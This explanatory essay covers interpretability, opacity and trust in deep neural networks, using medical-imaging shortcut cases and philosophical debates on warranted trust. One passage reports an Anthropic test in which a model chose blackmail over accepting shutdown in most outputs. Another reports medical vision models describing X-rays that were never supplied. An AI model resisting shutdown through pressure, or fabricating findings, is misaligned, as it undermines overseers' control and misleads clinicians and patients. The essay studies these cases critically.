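# The black-box problem in deep neural networks and its link to trust

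## What makes a deep neural network a black box

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Most of the numbers that define this arithmetic are set by a training procedure that uses examples, not chosen by a person. The result is often a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. The black-box problem is the difficulty this causes for anyone who has to rely on such a system or answer for what it does. Scientists now use these networks widely, and *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) lists applications from diagnosing breast cancer to monitoring earthquakes in cities.

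The makers of a deep neural network usually have its training data, the training algorithm and every number in the finished network, yet many of them still call it opaque, meaning that something about it keeps people from understanding how it produces its outputs. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a recorded talk, starts from the question of what explanation people lack if they know everything that goes on inside the network.

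### A network small enough to read

A neural network is built from units. The Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe a unit as multiplying each of its input numbers by a weight, adding up the products and one more number (the bias), and applying a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" layers, and a deep network has several.

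Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches, x1 and x2, is on, and 0 otherwise. No single weighted sum can do it. Whatever the weights, the sum's outputs for "both off" and "both on" add up to the same total as its outputs for the two mixed cases, and the task requires totals of 0 and 2. Two hidden units are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
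|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can follow this network line by line. The unit h1 counts the switches that are on. The unit h2 stays at zero until the count passes one. The last line subtracts 2 from the count if both switches are on. The whole network consists of nine numbers: six weights and three biases, two of which are zero. Someone who had never seen it before could, with patience, work out what it does from those numbers alone.

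But a person who knew the answer wrote those numbers. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* explains that in 1969 a designer who knew the target function could build a multi-layer network for it by hand, but there was no broadly effective way to find the weights automatically. Training now finds them by starting from random weights, running an example through the network and measuring the error. It then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this process with the next example. The course handout *Worked Example* shows two such updates, calculated by hand, for a network of the same shape as the one above, and notes that two updates are not evidence that the network has solved the task.

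During this procedure, nobody states what a hidden unit is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

That hardly matters in a network with nine weights and biases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the size of Kimi K3, a language model the Chinese company introduced in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases together). Reading one parameter a second would take nearly 89,000 years. Ordinary software can also be too long for one person to read, but its programmers divided it into named parts with purposes and can often explain what they meant by them. Learned weights have no names, and no programmer chose them, so nobody can explain what each was meant to do. Comparing two networks is also hard, because units can change places without changing what the network computes.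 Søgaard points out that ten parameters in a single layer allow more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, which much of the later literature follows, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its model secret. A reader may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the model may work at a scale and in a manner that does not match human reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot understand it.

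Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show that secrecy is a separate problem from the mismatch between a network's scale and human understanding. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the parameters of its flagship model on the public repository Hugging Face in November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places that model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The weights are no longer secret, but a lay reader understands the model no better, and an expert who downloads the file has some three trillion unlabelled numbers. Publication is still useful because it lets outside researchers measure the model's activations, and they can hardly begin to interpret a network otherwise.

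*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity, but identifies her mismatch of scale as a variant of epistemic opacity, which Humphreys (2008) defines in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to check.

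Whether a network is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements count as "relevant". Humphreys uses the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. If every multiplication in a large network is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to human beings and no tool will change that. If knowing a manageable number of regularities among the multiplications would be enough to justify relying on the output, people may be able to overcome the opacity. Interpretability research depends on such regularities existing and on people being able to find them.

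Humphreys' definition is also relative to a person, which helps answer the common objection that most people don't understand their household appliances either. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the definition to current language models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards. One reader commented that he does not know how his refrigerator works either. Another replied that this does not matter, because the relevant experts can trace the cause when a refrigerator fails. For many purposes, a language model's engineers can no more do this than a refrigerator's owner can.

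### Which property of a network makes it opaque

Søgaard's article examines what prevents experts from explaining a deep neural network, and begins by distinguishing two things they might fail to explain. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. A doctor's reasons for a cancer diagnosis can be divided in the same way. "This patch on your scan looks like a tumour" corresponds to explaining inference, and "your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer" corresponds to explaining training.

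Earlier writers attributed the opacity of deep networks to five properties. The networks are large, compute with continuous values, and are nonlinear, for example because of the kink in ReLU. They are also "instrumental", in that their hidden units have no assigned meaning. Their training is "incremental" because it adjusts the weights a small batch of examples at a time, and the order of the batches affects the result. Søgaard tests a property by adding it to a model that everyone counts as readable and asking whether people can still follow the result. He does not test it by removing it from a deep network, since some other property might keep the network opaque. His readable models are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-else questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input separately.

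Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality all fail this test. Naive Bayes already computes with continuous probabilities. Decision trees are already nonlinear, and a function like ReLU works like a tax that starts above a threshold. A tree remains readable when one of its questions uses a compound quantity, such as mass computed from volume and density. The switch network supports Søgaard's point because it has continuous values, two kinks and two unlabeled hidden units, yet it could be explained in a paragraph.

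Size produces inference-opacity. Søgaard argues that this holds even for an enormous Naive Bayes classifier, whose parameters a person can go through one at a time, because many problems have no short solution. If the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the explanation for a 50-word review might be that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, and for a 100-word review that eight outweigh four. As the reviews lengthen, the list of words becomes too long to hold in short-term memory. Size does not produce training-opacity, however, since each parameter of that classifier is still a simple count over the training data.

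Training-opacity arises because training adjusts a network's parameters incrementally. Even a network with only two parameters would have it, because thousands or millions of examples would have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. Some incremental algorithms are exceptions because they provably produce the same model whatever the order of the examples. Inference-opacity does not depend on how a network was trained. Randomly chosen starting weights could, by a very unlikely chance, match those of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to interpret.

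One objection is that the combination of these properties, rather than any single one, makes networks opaque. Søgaard answers that some deep networks lack one or another of the five, that small models that are both instrumental and incremental are still readable, and that he has found no inference-opaque small model in the literature. He grants that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

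Size only partly explains why a deep neural network is a black box. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters, each parameter still means something on its own, such as how often a word appears in positive reviews, whereas a single weight deep inside a network does not. Size explains why nobody can take in the whole of either model, but it explains less well why reading part of the network reveals so little. Søgaard would say that a hidden unit becomes unreadable only when it mixes very many inputs, which is also a matter of size. That may be right, but "size" then covers both the number of parameters and the amount of mixing in each unit, and a method that reduces one does not necessarily reduce the other.

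### Explanations that fit and explanations that are true

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model has learned and why it gives an output. A model is interpretable by design if its builders made it so that people can read its own computation; the usual example is a small decision tree. The other route is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output after training. AIFIRM's *Notes On XAI And Optimization* (2026), written with decisions such as credit risk in mind, describes this second route as building the predictive model first, possibly a black box, and then applying an additional layer of analysis. A familiar product of this analysis is the attribution map, a picture or list that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

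A post hoc explanation has to be much smaller than the model, or nobody would be better off for having it, and so it has to leave things out. Researchers can prune away 19 of every 20 parameters in some networks with little loss of performance, but as Søgaard remarks, a twentieth of a million is still 50,000. He treats explanation as a kind of summary and writes the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

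(disagreement between the summary's outputs and the model's) + λ × (number of parameters in the summary)

The constant λ sets the weight given to brevity. A high value produces a summary that people can understand but that departs further from the original.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The switch network adds its two inputs and never compares them, so it is unfaithful to explain the network as checking whether the inputs differ. That explanation is still plausible, because it is short and gives the right output in all four rows of the table. It fails for other inputs. If both switches are set to 0.5, the inputs do not differ, but their sum is 1 and the network outputs 1. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, the inputs differ, but the network outputs 0.

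Søgaard's formula gives this false explanation a disagreement of zero on the four original inputs. So matching outputs are not enough to make an explanation faithful, at least when the comparison covers only familiar inputs. The error appears on unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want a warning. Anyone can catch it in a network of nine numbers by looking at the equations, but the people who need an explanation of a large network cannot check it that way.

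### Whether "black box" is the right name

Several writers think the black-box metaphor does harm. Grandinetti's 2026 article *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime* aims to resist what it describes as pressure from big technology companies to leave AI to the experts and not "look under the hood". According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the article combines critical theory with a reading of code for two common models, linear regression and decision trees. One of its examples is the strong correlation between ice cream sales and murder rates, which misleads anyone who forgets that both vary with temperature.

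This is a fair answer to people who call every algorithm a black box. It does not apply to deep networks, because the two models it explains were already readable, and small decision trees are Søgaard's standard for a readable model. The same method would also be hard to apply to deep networks. The code that runs a deep network is fairly short and consists of instructions to multiply and add. What the network does with a given input depends on its weights, which reading the code does not explain.

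Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) argue in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that critics of AI depend on frameworks taken from earlier ideas of computation, a habit they call "the black box casuistry". The criticism has some merit. When an older program was a black box to the public, its programmers generally understood its rules, so opening it meant making them disclose those rules. Someone who thinks of a neural network in the same way will expect disclosure to do more than it can.

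Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes a sharper charge, that the industry profits from the mystery. It discusses a test by the AI company Anthropic in which the prompt left a model two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and 84% of the resulting texts described blackmail. The article argues that the model followed statistical patterns set off by the prompt, and that companies present a gap in the mathematics as though it were a mind making moral choices. The newsletter post that announced it, also called *The Black Box Myth*, adds that people do know why models write what they write, and that the reason is the data. That is true of the data as a whole, but it does not identify which data led to a given text or what the model would write if the prompt changed a little. Training-opacity and inference-opacity leave these questions open, even if the article is right about the industry.

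Søgaard has doubts about the term "black box". All of a network's computations are explicit, and someone could in theory print them out, so the inside is "too complex" rather than inaccessible. He compares the network with a doctor who has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows and may be diagnosing by the eyebrows without knowing it. Nobody can print out her reasoning, and her own report of it may be wrong, so she is more of a black box than the network if the term means something that nobody can open. A large network is still a black box under the definition used here, which is a system whose inner workings people do not understand. The term misleads mainly by suggesting that people will never understand these systems, and some researchers now argue that language models are easier to interpret than most people believed.

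## How opacity weakens the grounds for trusting a model

A hospital that buys a network to read X-rays wants it for next year's patients, and nobody has tested it on them. What the hospital has is a score on past patients. Whether that score is a good reason to rely on the network depends partly on how the network earned it, and with a black box nobody knows. Written out in steps, the argument is:

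1. To rely on a model is to expect it to keep some commitment in conditions that nobody has yet seen.
2. A good test score supports that expectation only if the cues that earned the score will still go with the right answer in those conditions.
3. Opacity hides which cues the model uses.
4. So a good score from an opaque model, taken alone, leaves the expectation under-supported.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is also the easiest to question. The first is close to a definition, and the third applies the general meaning of inference-opacity to cues. If next year's patients resemble the test patients in every respect, whatever cue worked in the test will keep working, and nobody needs to know what it was. The second premise is still true in that case, but its condition is met automatically. The argument therefore has force only where the conditions of use differ from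 the test in a way that breaks some cues and leaves others intact. How often that happens is an empirical question.

This conclusion leaves open that other evidence might make up for what the score lacks, without anyone looking inside the model. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) goes further and holds that transparency is necessary for trust. The four steps don't establish this, and some philosophers reply that a reliable record is enough.

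### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call the "commitment" in the first premise a contract. On their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires risk, such as the money a loan officer could lose if she relies on a model's credit scores and an applicant defaults. The contract may be to give correct answers, protect privacy or treat two groups alike. It also applies to a particular context, since a model can keep it for patients like those in its training data and break it for others. Jacovi and colleagues want people to state the contract, because "I trust this model" means little unless they say what they trust it to do.

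Trustworthiness is the model's actual capacity to keep the contract. Trust is a person's attitude, and either can exist without the other. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one can ask whether a change in the model's capacity could change the person's trust. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Her trust would stay the same if someone ruined the model's predictions, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. This holds even though good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both.

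*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about misplaced trust to the 1980s, long before deep learning. Early studies from that decade found that people followed computer-based decision aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. Accidents in the same period showed operators trusting their control systems too little.

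Warranted trust can have two sources. Trust is *intrinsic* if the user both understands how the model reaches its outputs and finds that this matches her idea of how it should reach them. A layperson might follow every branch of a small decision tree for a medical task and still gain no intrinsic trust, because she does not know what good medical reasoning looks like. Trust is *extrinsic* if it comes from observed behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For a model, the evidence may be an expert's opinion of it, its record in use, or its results on a test set.

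Opacity removes the intrinsic source of trust and leaves the extrinsic one, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". For extrinsic trust, they require the test cases to be distributed like the future cases, so that a model can pass the test only if it is able to keep the contract. This requirement restates the second premise as a condition on the test.

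### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test set contains 500 chest scans from hospital A, 450 of them from sick patients, and 500 from hospital B, 50 of them from sick patients. Each hospital's equipment stamps its own marker on the scans. One model uses only the marker, classifying every patient from A as sick and every patient from B as healthy. A second model uses the appearance of the lungs and correctly classifies 90% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones.

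| Correct answers | Marker-reader | Lung-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 450 sick | 450 | 405 |
| Hospital A, 50 healthy | 0 | 45 |
| Hospital B, 50 sick | 0 | 45 |
| Hospital B, 450 healthy | 450 | 405 |
| Total out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Third hospital, half of patients sick | 50% | 90% |

Both models are right on 900 of 1,000 scans, with 450 of 500 at each hospital, so scoring hospitals A and B separately would not distinguish them. At a third hospital, where every scan has the same marker and half the patients are sick, the model that relies on the marker gives every patient the same answer and is right half the time. The model that relies on the lungs is still right nine times in ten, provided the disease looks the same there.

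The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but fails elsewhere. A model that uses it can still fulfill a narrow contract to be correct for 90% of patients from A and B in these proportions, but it cannot fulfill the wider contract that the third hospital wants. Because such a model can pass the test, passing does not warrant trust in the wider contract, even when the buyer happens to have the model that reads the lungs.

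The test data contained evidence against the marker-reader. It raised a false alarm for all 50 of A's healthy patients and missed all 50 of B's sick ones. Anyone who compared sick and healthy patients *within* one hospital would have seen that the model could not tell them apart, but they would first have had to suspect that the hospital mattered. Real scans could be divided by scanner, posture, age, file compression or many other factors, and people cannot inspect an opaque model to find out which to try.

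Knowing which cue a model uses can also help when its accuracy stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time and an explanation that shows which kinds of cases it tends to get right. Users can then rely on the model for those cases and ignore it for the rest.

### A road, a horse and an aeroplane

Researchers often name this kind of success after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

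Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes an early case from 1991. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, would steer a military Humvee for a few minutes while a neural network learned from a camera and his movements, and then let the network drive. It drove well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. Pomerleau found the cause only through extensive behavioural testing, which judges a model solely by its outputs on chosen inputs, in this case different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road.

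*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers for a public set of 9,963 photographs, both with excellent test scores. For one of them, attribution maps put most of the weight for "horse" on the lower left corner of certain pictures. That corner contained a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and had gone unnoticed until then. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

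This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. The deep network that the team compared it with relied mainly on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. The horse case therefore shows how a good score can hide a shortcut, but it is not evidence that deep networks are especially prone to shortcuts.

The deep network used a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded the borders of the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. Inspecting the maps by hand for all 20 categories had not revealed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only with a program that sorts the maps of many images into clusters, so that an unusual strategy stands out as a group.

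### Chest X-rays

The two-hospital example has a close counterpart in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

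The network scored 0.931 on new patients from its two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same pooled test of Mount Sinai and NIH patients. That rule is useless within a single hospital, and the network's own scores were lower there, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The network most likely scored higher on the pooled test because it gained from telling the hospitals apart.

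A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different patients or looser labelling, so the team also ran a controlled test. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
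|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With the lopsided data, the network looked much better but did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. The result is still the best evidence for the second premise, because the team changed little except how useful the hospital was as a cue. The natural comparisons were more mixed. Networks trained at Mount Sinai alone or the NIH alone showed no significant drop in Indiana.

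Testing on different data exposed this fault without anyone inspecting the network's internals. Zech and colleagues did use attribution maps, but on a separate network trained to identify the hospital an image came from. That network was right for over 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most other regions also indicated the hospital, so removing the token would not have hidden it.

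*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that testing at another hospital solves the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that several groups had published early in the pandemic. Its positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another source, in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region and seemed a cleaner set, also did badly on outside data.

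The changed test data showed that something was wrong, and attribution maps suggested the cause. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but often also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team then swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, a bigger effect than nearly all of 1,000 random patch swaps.

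Some of the cues still worked in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at both new and old hospitals. A detector could use such cues to do well on outside data without recognising the disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, where a network may learn to spot the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Tubes accompany collapsed lungs at other hospitals too, so a test there might not reveal the problem. In an emergency department, however, the network could miss patients who have no tube yet. The "conditions not yet seen" in the first premise therefore include a new use at the same hospital, and an outside test covers only the differences its designers thought of.

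These failures occurred in tests, and the sources report no harm to patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave's team worked, quotes him as saying that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, possibly only for research.

Researchers can also examine the data before building a diagnostic model from it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive X-rays from the negative ones. Both properties separated them in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check is useful, but each network finds only the shortcut it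 was designed to find.

### Recent cases

Models developed since 2020 still rely on shortcuts. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports on a University of Warwick study of models that predict a tumour's molecular properties from microscope images. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples across four types of cancer. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with another property called microsatellite instability, so a model can predict the first by detecting the second. When the researchers tested models only on patients who were alike in such a property, accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, against about 75% for a prediction from the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already record. The researchers exposed the fault without data from a new hospital, but they had to think of dividing the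 patients in this way.

Models that answer questions about images can be tested more bluntly by leaving the image out. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked models questions such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without attaching an X-ray. They counted every reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that all 12 models tested did this to some degree, and that most of the time the models described an image that did not exist. The models also did well on standard benchmarks without images. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan, though this doesn't show that the model ignores a scan when it has one.

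*Mirage Probes* (2026) later examined two open models and found that a simple linear classifier could pick out mirage-like answers from their activations even when an image was present. But information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and gives the example of a test of 20 pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology, which showed only that they encoded differences between centres. The evidence of reliance came from experiments that deliberately tied the centre to the diagnosis and then linked the models' access to technical cues with their errors.

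In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi searched an image network for attention heads that focused on something odd. Attention heads are the components that determine which parts of an image the network draws on. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one of the 144 heads concentrated on the corner where hospitals stamp text. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images but not in the others, which is good evidence that the text had been attracting the head's attention.

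They then switched the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. About 5% of the diagnoses changed, and no more often for X-rays with the corner effect than for the rest. When they switched off two more heads as well, about 10% changed, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads the signal over other components and that output tests cannot detect the shortcut. That is possible, but one would expect the same results if the diagnosis did not depend on the text at all. The network in which they first found the head had also learned from ordinary photographs, not X-rays, so a link between corner text and disease cannot explain the head's behaviour there. A more direct test would be to change the text and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave's team did with the side markers.

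## Whether a system that cannot be explained can deserve trust

Behavioural testing exposed many of these shortcuts without anyone examining the network's internal workings. Some philosophers conclude that a good enough record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Others think that even an excellent record is evidence for only part of what trust requires. Part of the dispute is about the word "trust", since the two sides differ on what a system needs, besides a good record, before the word applies to people's attitude to it.

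### Competence and goodwill

People rely on light bulbs, but they don't feel betrayed when a bulb fails, as they might when a friend gives away a secret. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, therefore describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which some philosophers identify with goodwill and others with commitment. Jacovi and colleagues centre their account of trust on a contract, which includes no such factor.

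In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach bases the case for explanation on his account of trust. He holds that trusting people with a task is fitting only if there is good reason to believe both that they are competent and that they would act on the truster's behalf. In his example, a broker earns a client a good return from coal and oil companies, knowing that she wants to fight climate change. The broker is competent and has stolen nothing, yet the client may rightly feel betrayed. So trust requires some insight into how and why the trusted party acts, and a deep neural network offers none. Von Eschenbach grants that such a network may be more reliable than a person, but reliability is only part of what he means by trust.

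A patient needs the reasons for her doctor's particular decision, at a level where she can compare them with her own interests. She can trust the doctor without studying the pathology of her disease. Similarly, a broker's client does not ask to see every computation, and a full account of the broker's brain would not reassure him.

The argument from goodwill in the broker example does not show that a network has to be transparent. The client could turn her concern about how the broker invests into a requirement she can check, by writing "no fossil fuels" into the agreement and reading the list of holdings. She could not do the same with his motives, but a network has no motives to reveal. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) concludes that the methods for explaining black boxes do not supply reasons of this kind, because such reasons presuppose a decision-maker with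 recognisable concerns and beliefs. Interpretability therefore will not provide a motive for an output. It may help to identify which cues produced the output, but so may experiments on the inputs.

A better example for von Eschenbach comes from Durán and Pozzi, who discuss a network reported to identify criminals accurately from photographs of their faces. A judge who sentenced someone for the curve of his nose would violate due process, however accurate the network was. So it matters how a system reaches its outputs. But people can object to this network without looking inside it, because they know its input is a face. It is harder to judge a network whose input mixes proper and improper evidence, such as a video of a court hearing, which contains both the testimony and the witness's face. An accurate output does not show which of them the network used.

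### A good record without an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, agrees that some kinds of trust require an explanation but denies that those kinds are appropriate for AI. He gives examples in an Australian radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If he trusts someone to look after his cat out of goodwill, he has to understand why she does it. He thinks present AI systems have no goodwill, so it is a mistake to trust them in that way. He recommends more moderate kinds of trust. One is an "unquestioning attitude", which means relying on a thing without constantly asking whether one should. Another is giving it discretionary authority, which means letting it make decisions in one's place and expecting it to work as its makers said it would. Baron holds that a good track record is enough for both.

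The usual comparisons with everyday technology don't quite show that a system nobody can explain can deserve trust. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, but engineers do know. Baron instead imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers, over many uses, that it is very good at suggesting recipes he likes. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but relying on it still seems reasonable. Baron says an explanation would make relying on it easier but isn't required.

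The device, though, performs the same task for the same person, who learns at dinner whether it has failed and loses little if it has. A network that predicts disease may be used on new kinds of patients, and its errors may go unnoticed for years. Duede (2022) denies that past reliability alone can justify relying on deep learning models. Baron would presumably respond by collecting better evidence, since he suggests measuring a diagnostic system's accuracy in different countries. That helps, but such tests can miss shortcuts that also work at other hospitals, as the COVID-19 detectors showed.

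Fan's 2025 reply to Baron is titled *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron allows appropriate trust in an unexplainable system given a "sound inductive basis", while Fan holds that opacity disqualifies the system as an object of trust. Fan's claim is about whether a system deserves trust, so it is compatible with people trusting opaque systems every day. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If opacity always made the inductive basis unsound, Baron's own condition would rule out appropriate trust in opaque systems, but the alien device suggests that it does not always do so. Mitchell (2025) makes the more modest claim that opacity by itself should not *entirely* prevent people from trusting AI. One can accept this and still think that opacity weakens the case for trust in most situations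 that matter.

Medicine offers a precedent for trust without explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin before they knew exactly how it worked because they knew it helped with certain complaints. London (2019) argues that accuracy may often be enough for medical AI too. Trust of this kind is only reliance. Véliz and colleagues replied in 2021 that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many black-box algorithms change as they receive new information, and that how an algorithm works depends on people. A hospital can handle the changes by keeping to one version and retesting after each update. The second objection is harder to answer, because a hospital can sometimes choose a model whose workings are readable, an option that doctors prescribing aspirin did not have.

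### What a reliable output allows a doctor to do

Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop the appeal to reliability into a fuller theory called computational reliabilism. As Durán and Pozzi summarise it, the theory takes a system's opacity as given and relies on indicators of its reliability, such as its technical robustness, its fit with established scientific practice in computing, and the social process by which scientists come to accept its results. A good test score alone would not be enough.

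Durán and Pozzi also argue that transparency leads to a regress. If a second program explains the first, people need some reason to believe the second, which may be biased or leave out an important mechanism. A third program could explain the second, and so on, until people either reach a program they can check or accept one without checking it. This is a real problem for post hoc explanations, but not for models that are interpretable by design. Reliability has a similar regress, because somebody has to vouch for the tests. An experiment can also stop the regress early. DeGrave's team checked its attribution maps by swapping the side markers on the X-rays, so it did not need a second map to explain the first.

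Durán and Jongsma argue that a system's reliability may entitle a doctor to believe its diagnosis but does not by itself entitle her to act on it. She still has to deliberate about what would be good for the patient. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees with them that medical AI cannot and should not replace physicians. *Response*, a critical reply, objects that Durán and Jongsma conflate distinct technical concepts and ignore the methods that safety-critical fields already use. The second objection counts against their defense of reliabilism more than against reliabilism itself, since a reliabilist can welcome better methods of testing.

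*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that a doctor who accepts an opaque system's output may be right only by luck, even if she has evidence that the system is reliable, because from her perspective the output could easily be false. A belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. A reliabilist might fairly reply that doctors often have to act on less than knowledge. But the doctor also has a practical problem, because she cannot tell the system's errors from its successes.

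Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations too, because a model's accuracy reveals little about the results of the whole process in which people use it. Difficulties with human oversight can make those results worse even when the model is more accurate than what it replaced. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor who cannot tell which diagnoses are wrong overrules ten at random. On average she corrects one error and creates nine, leaving 82 correct diagnoses. The arithmetic could equally support leaving the doctor out, but Buijsman recommends against uses that largely replace human decisions and leave people to check outputs, though he accepts opaque systems in other roles.

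### Trust as a probability

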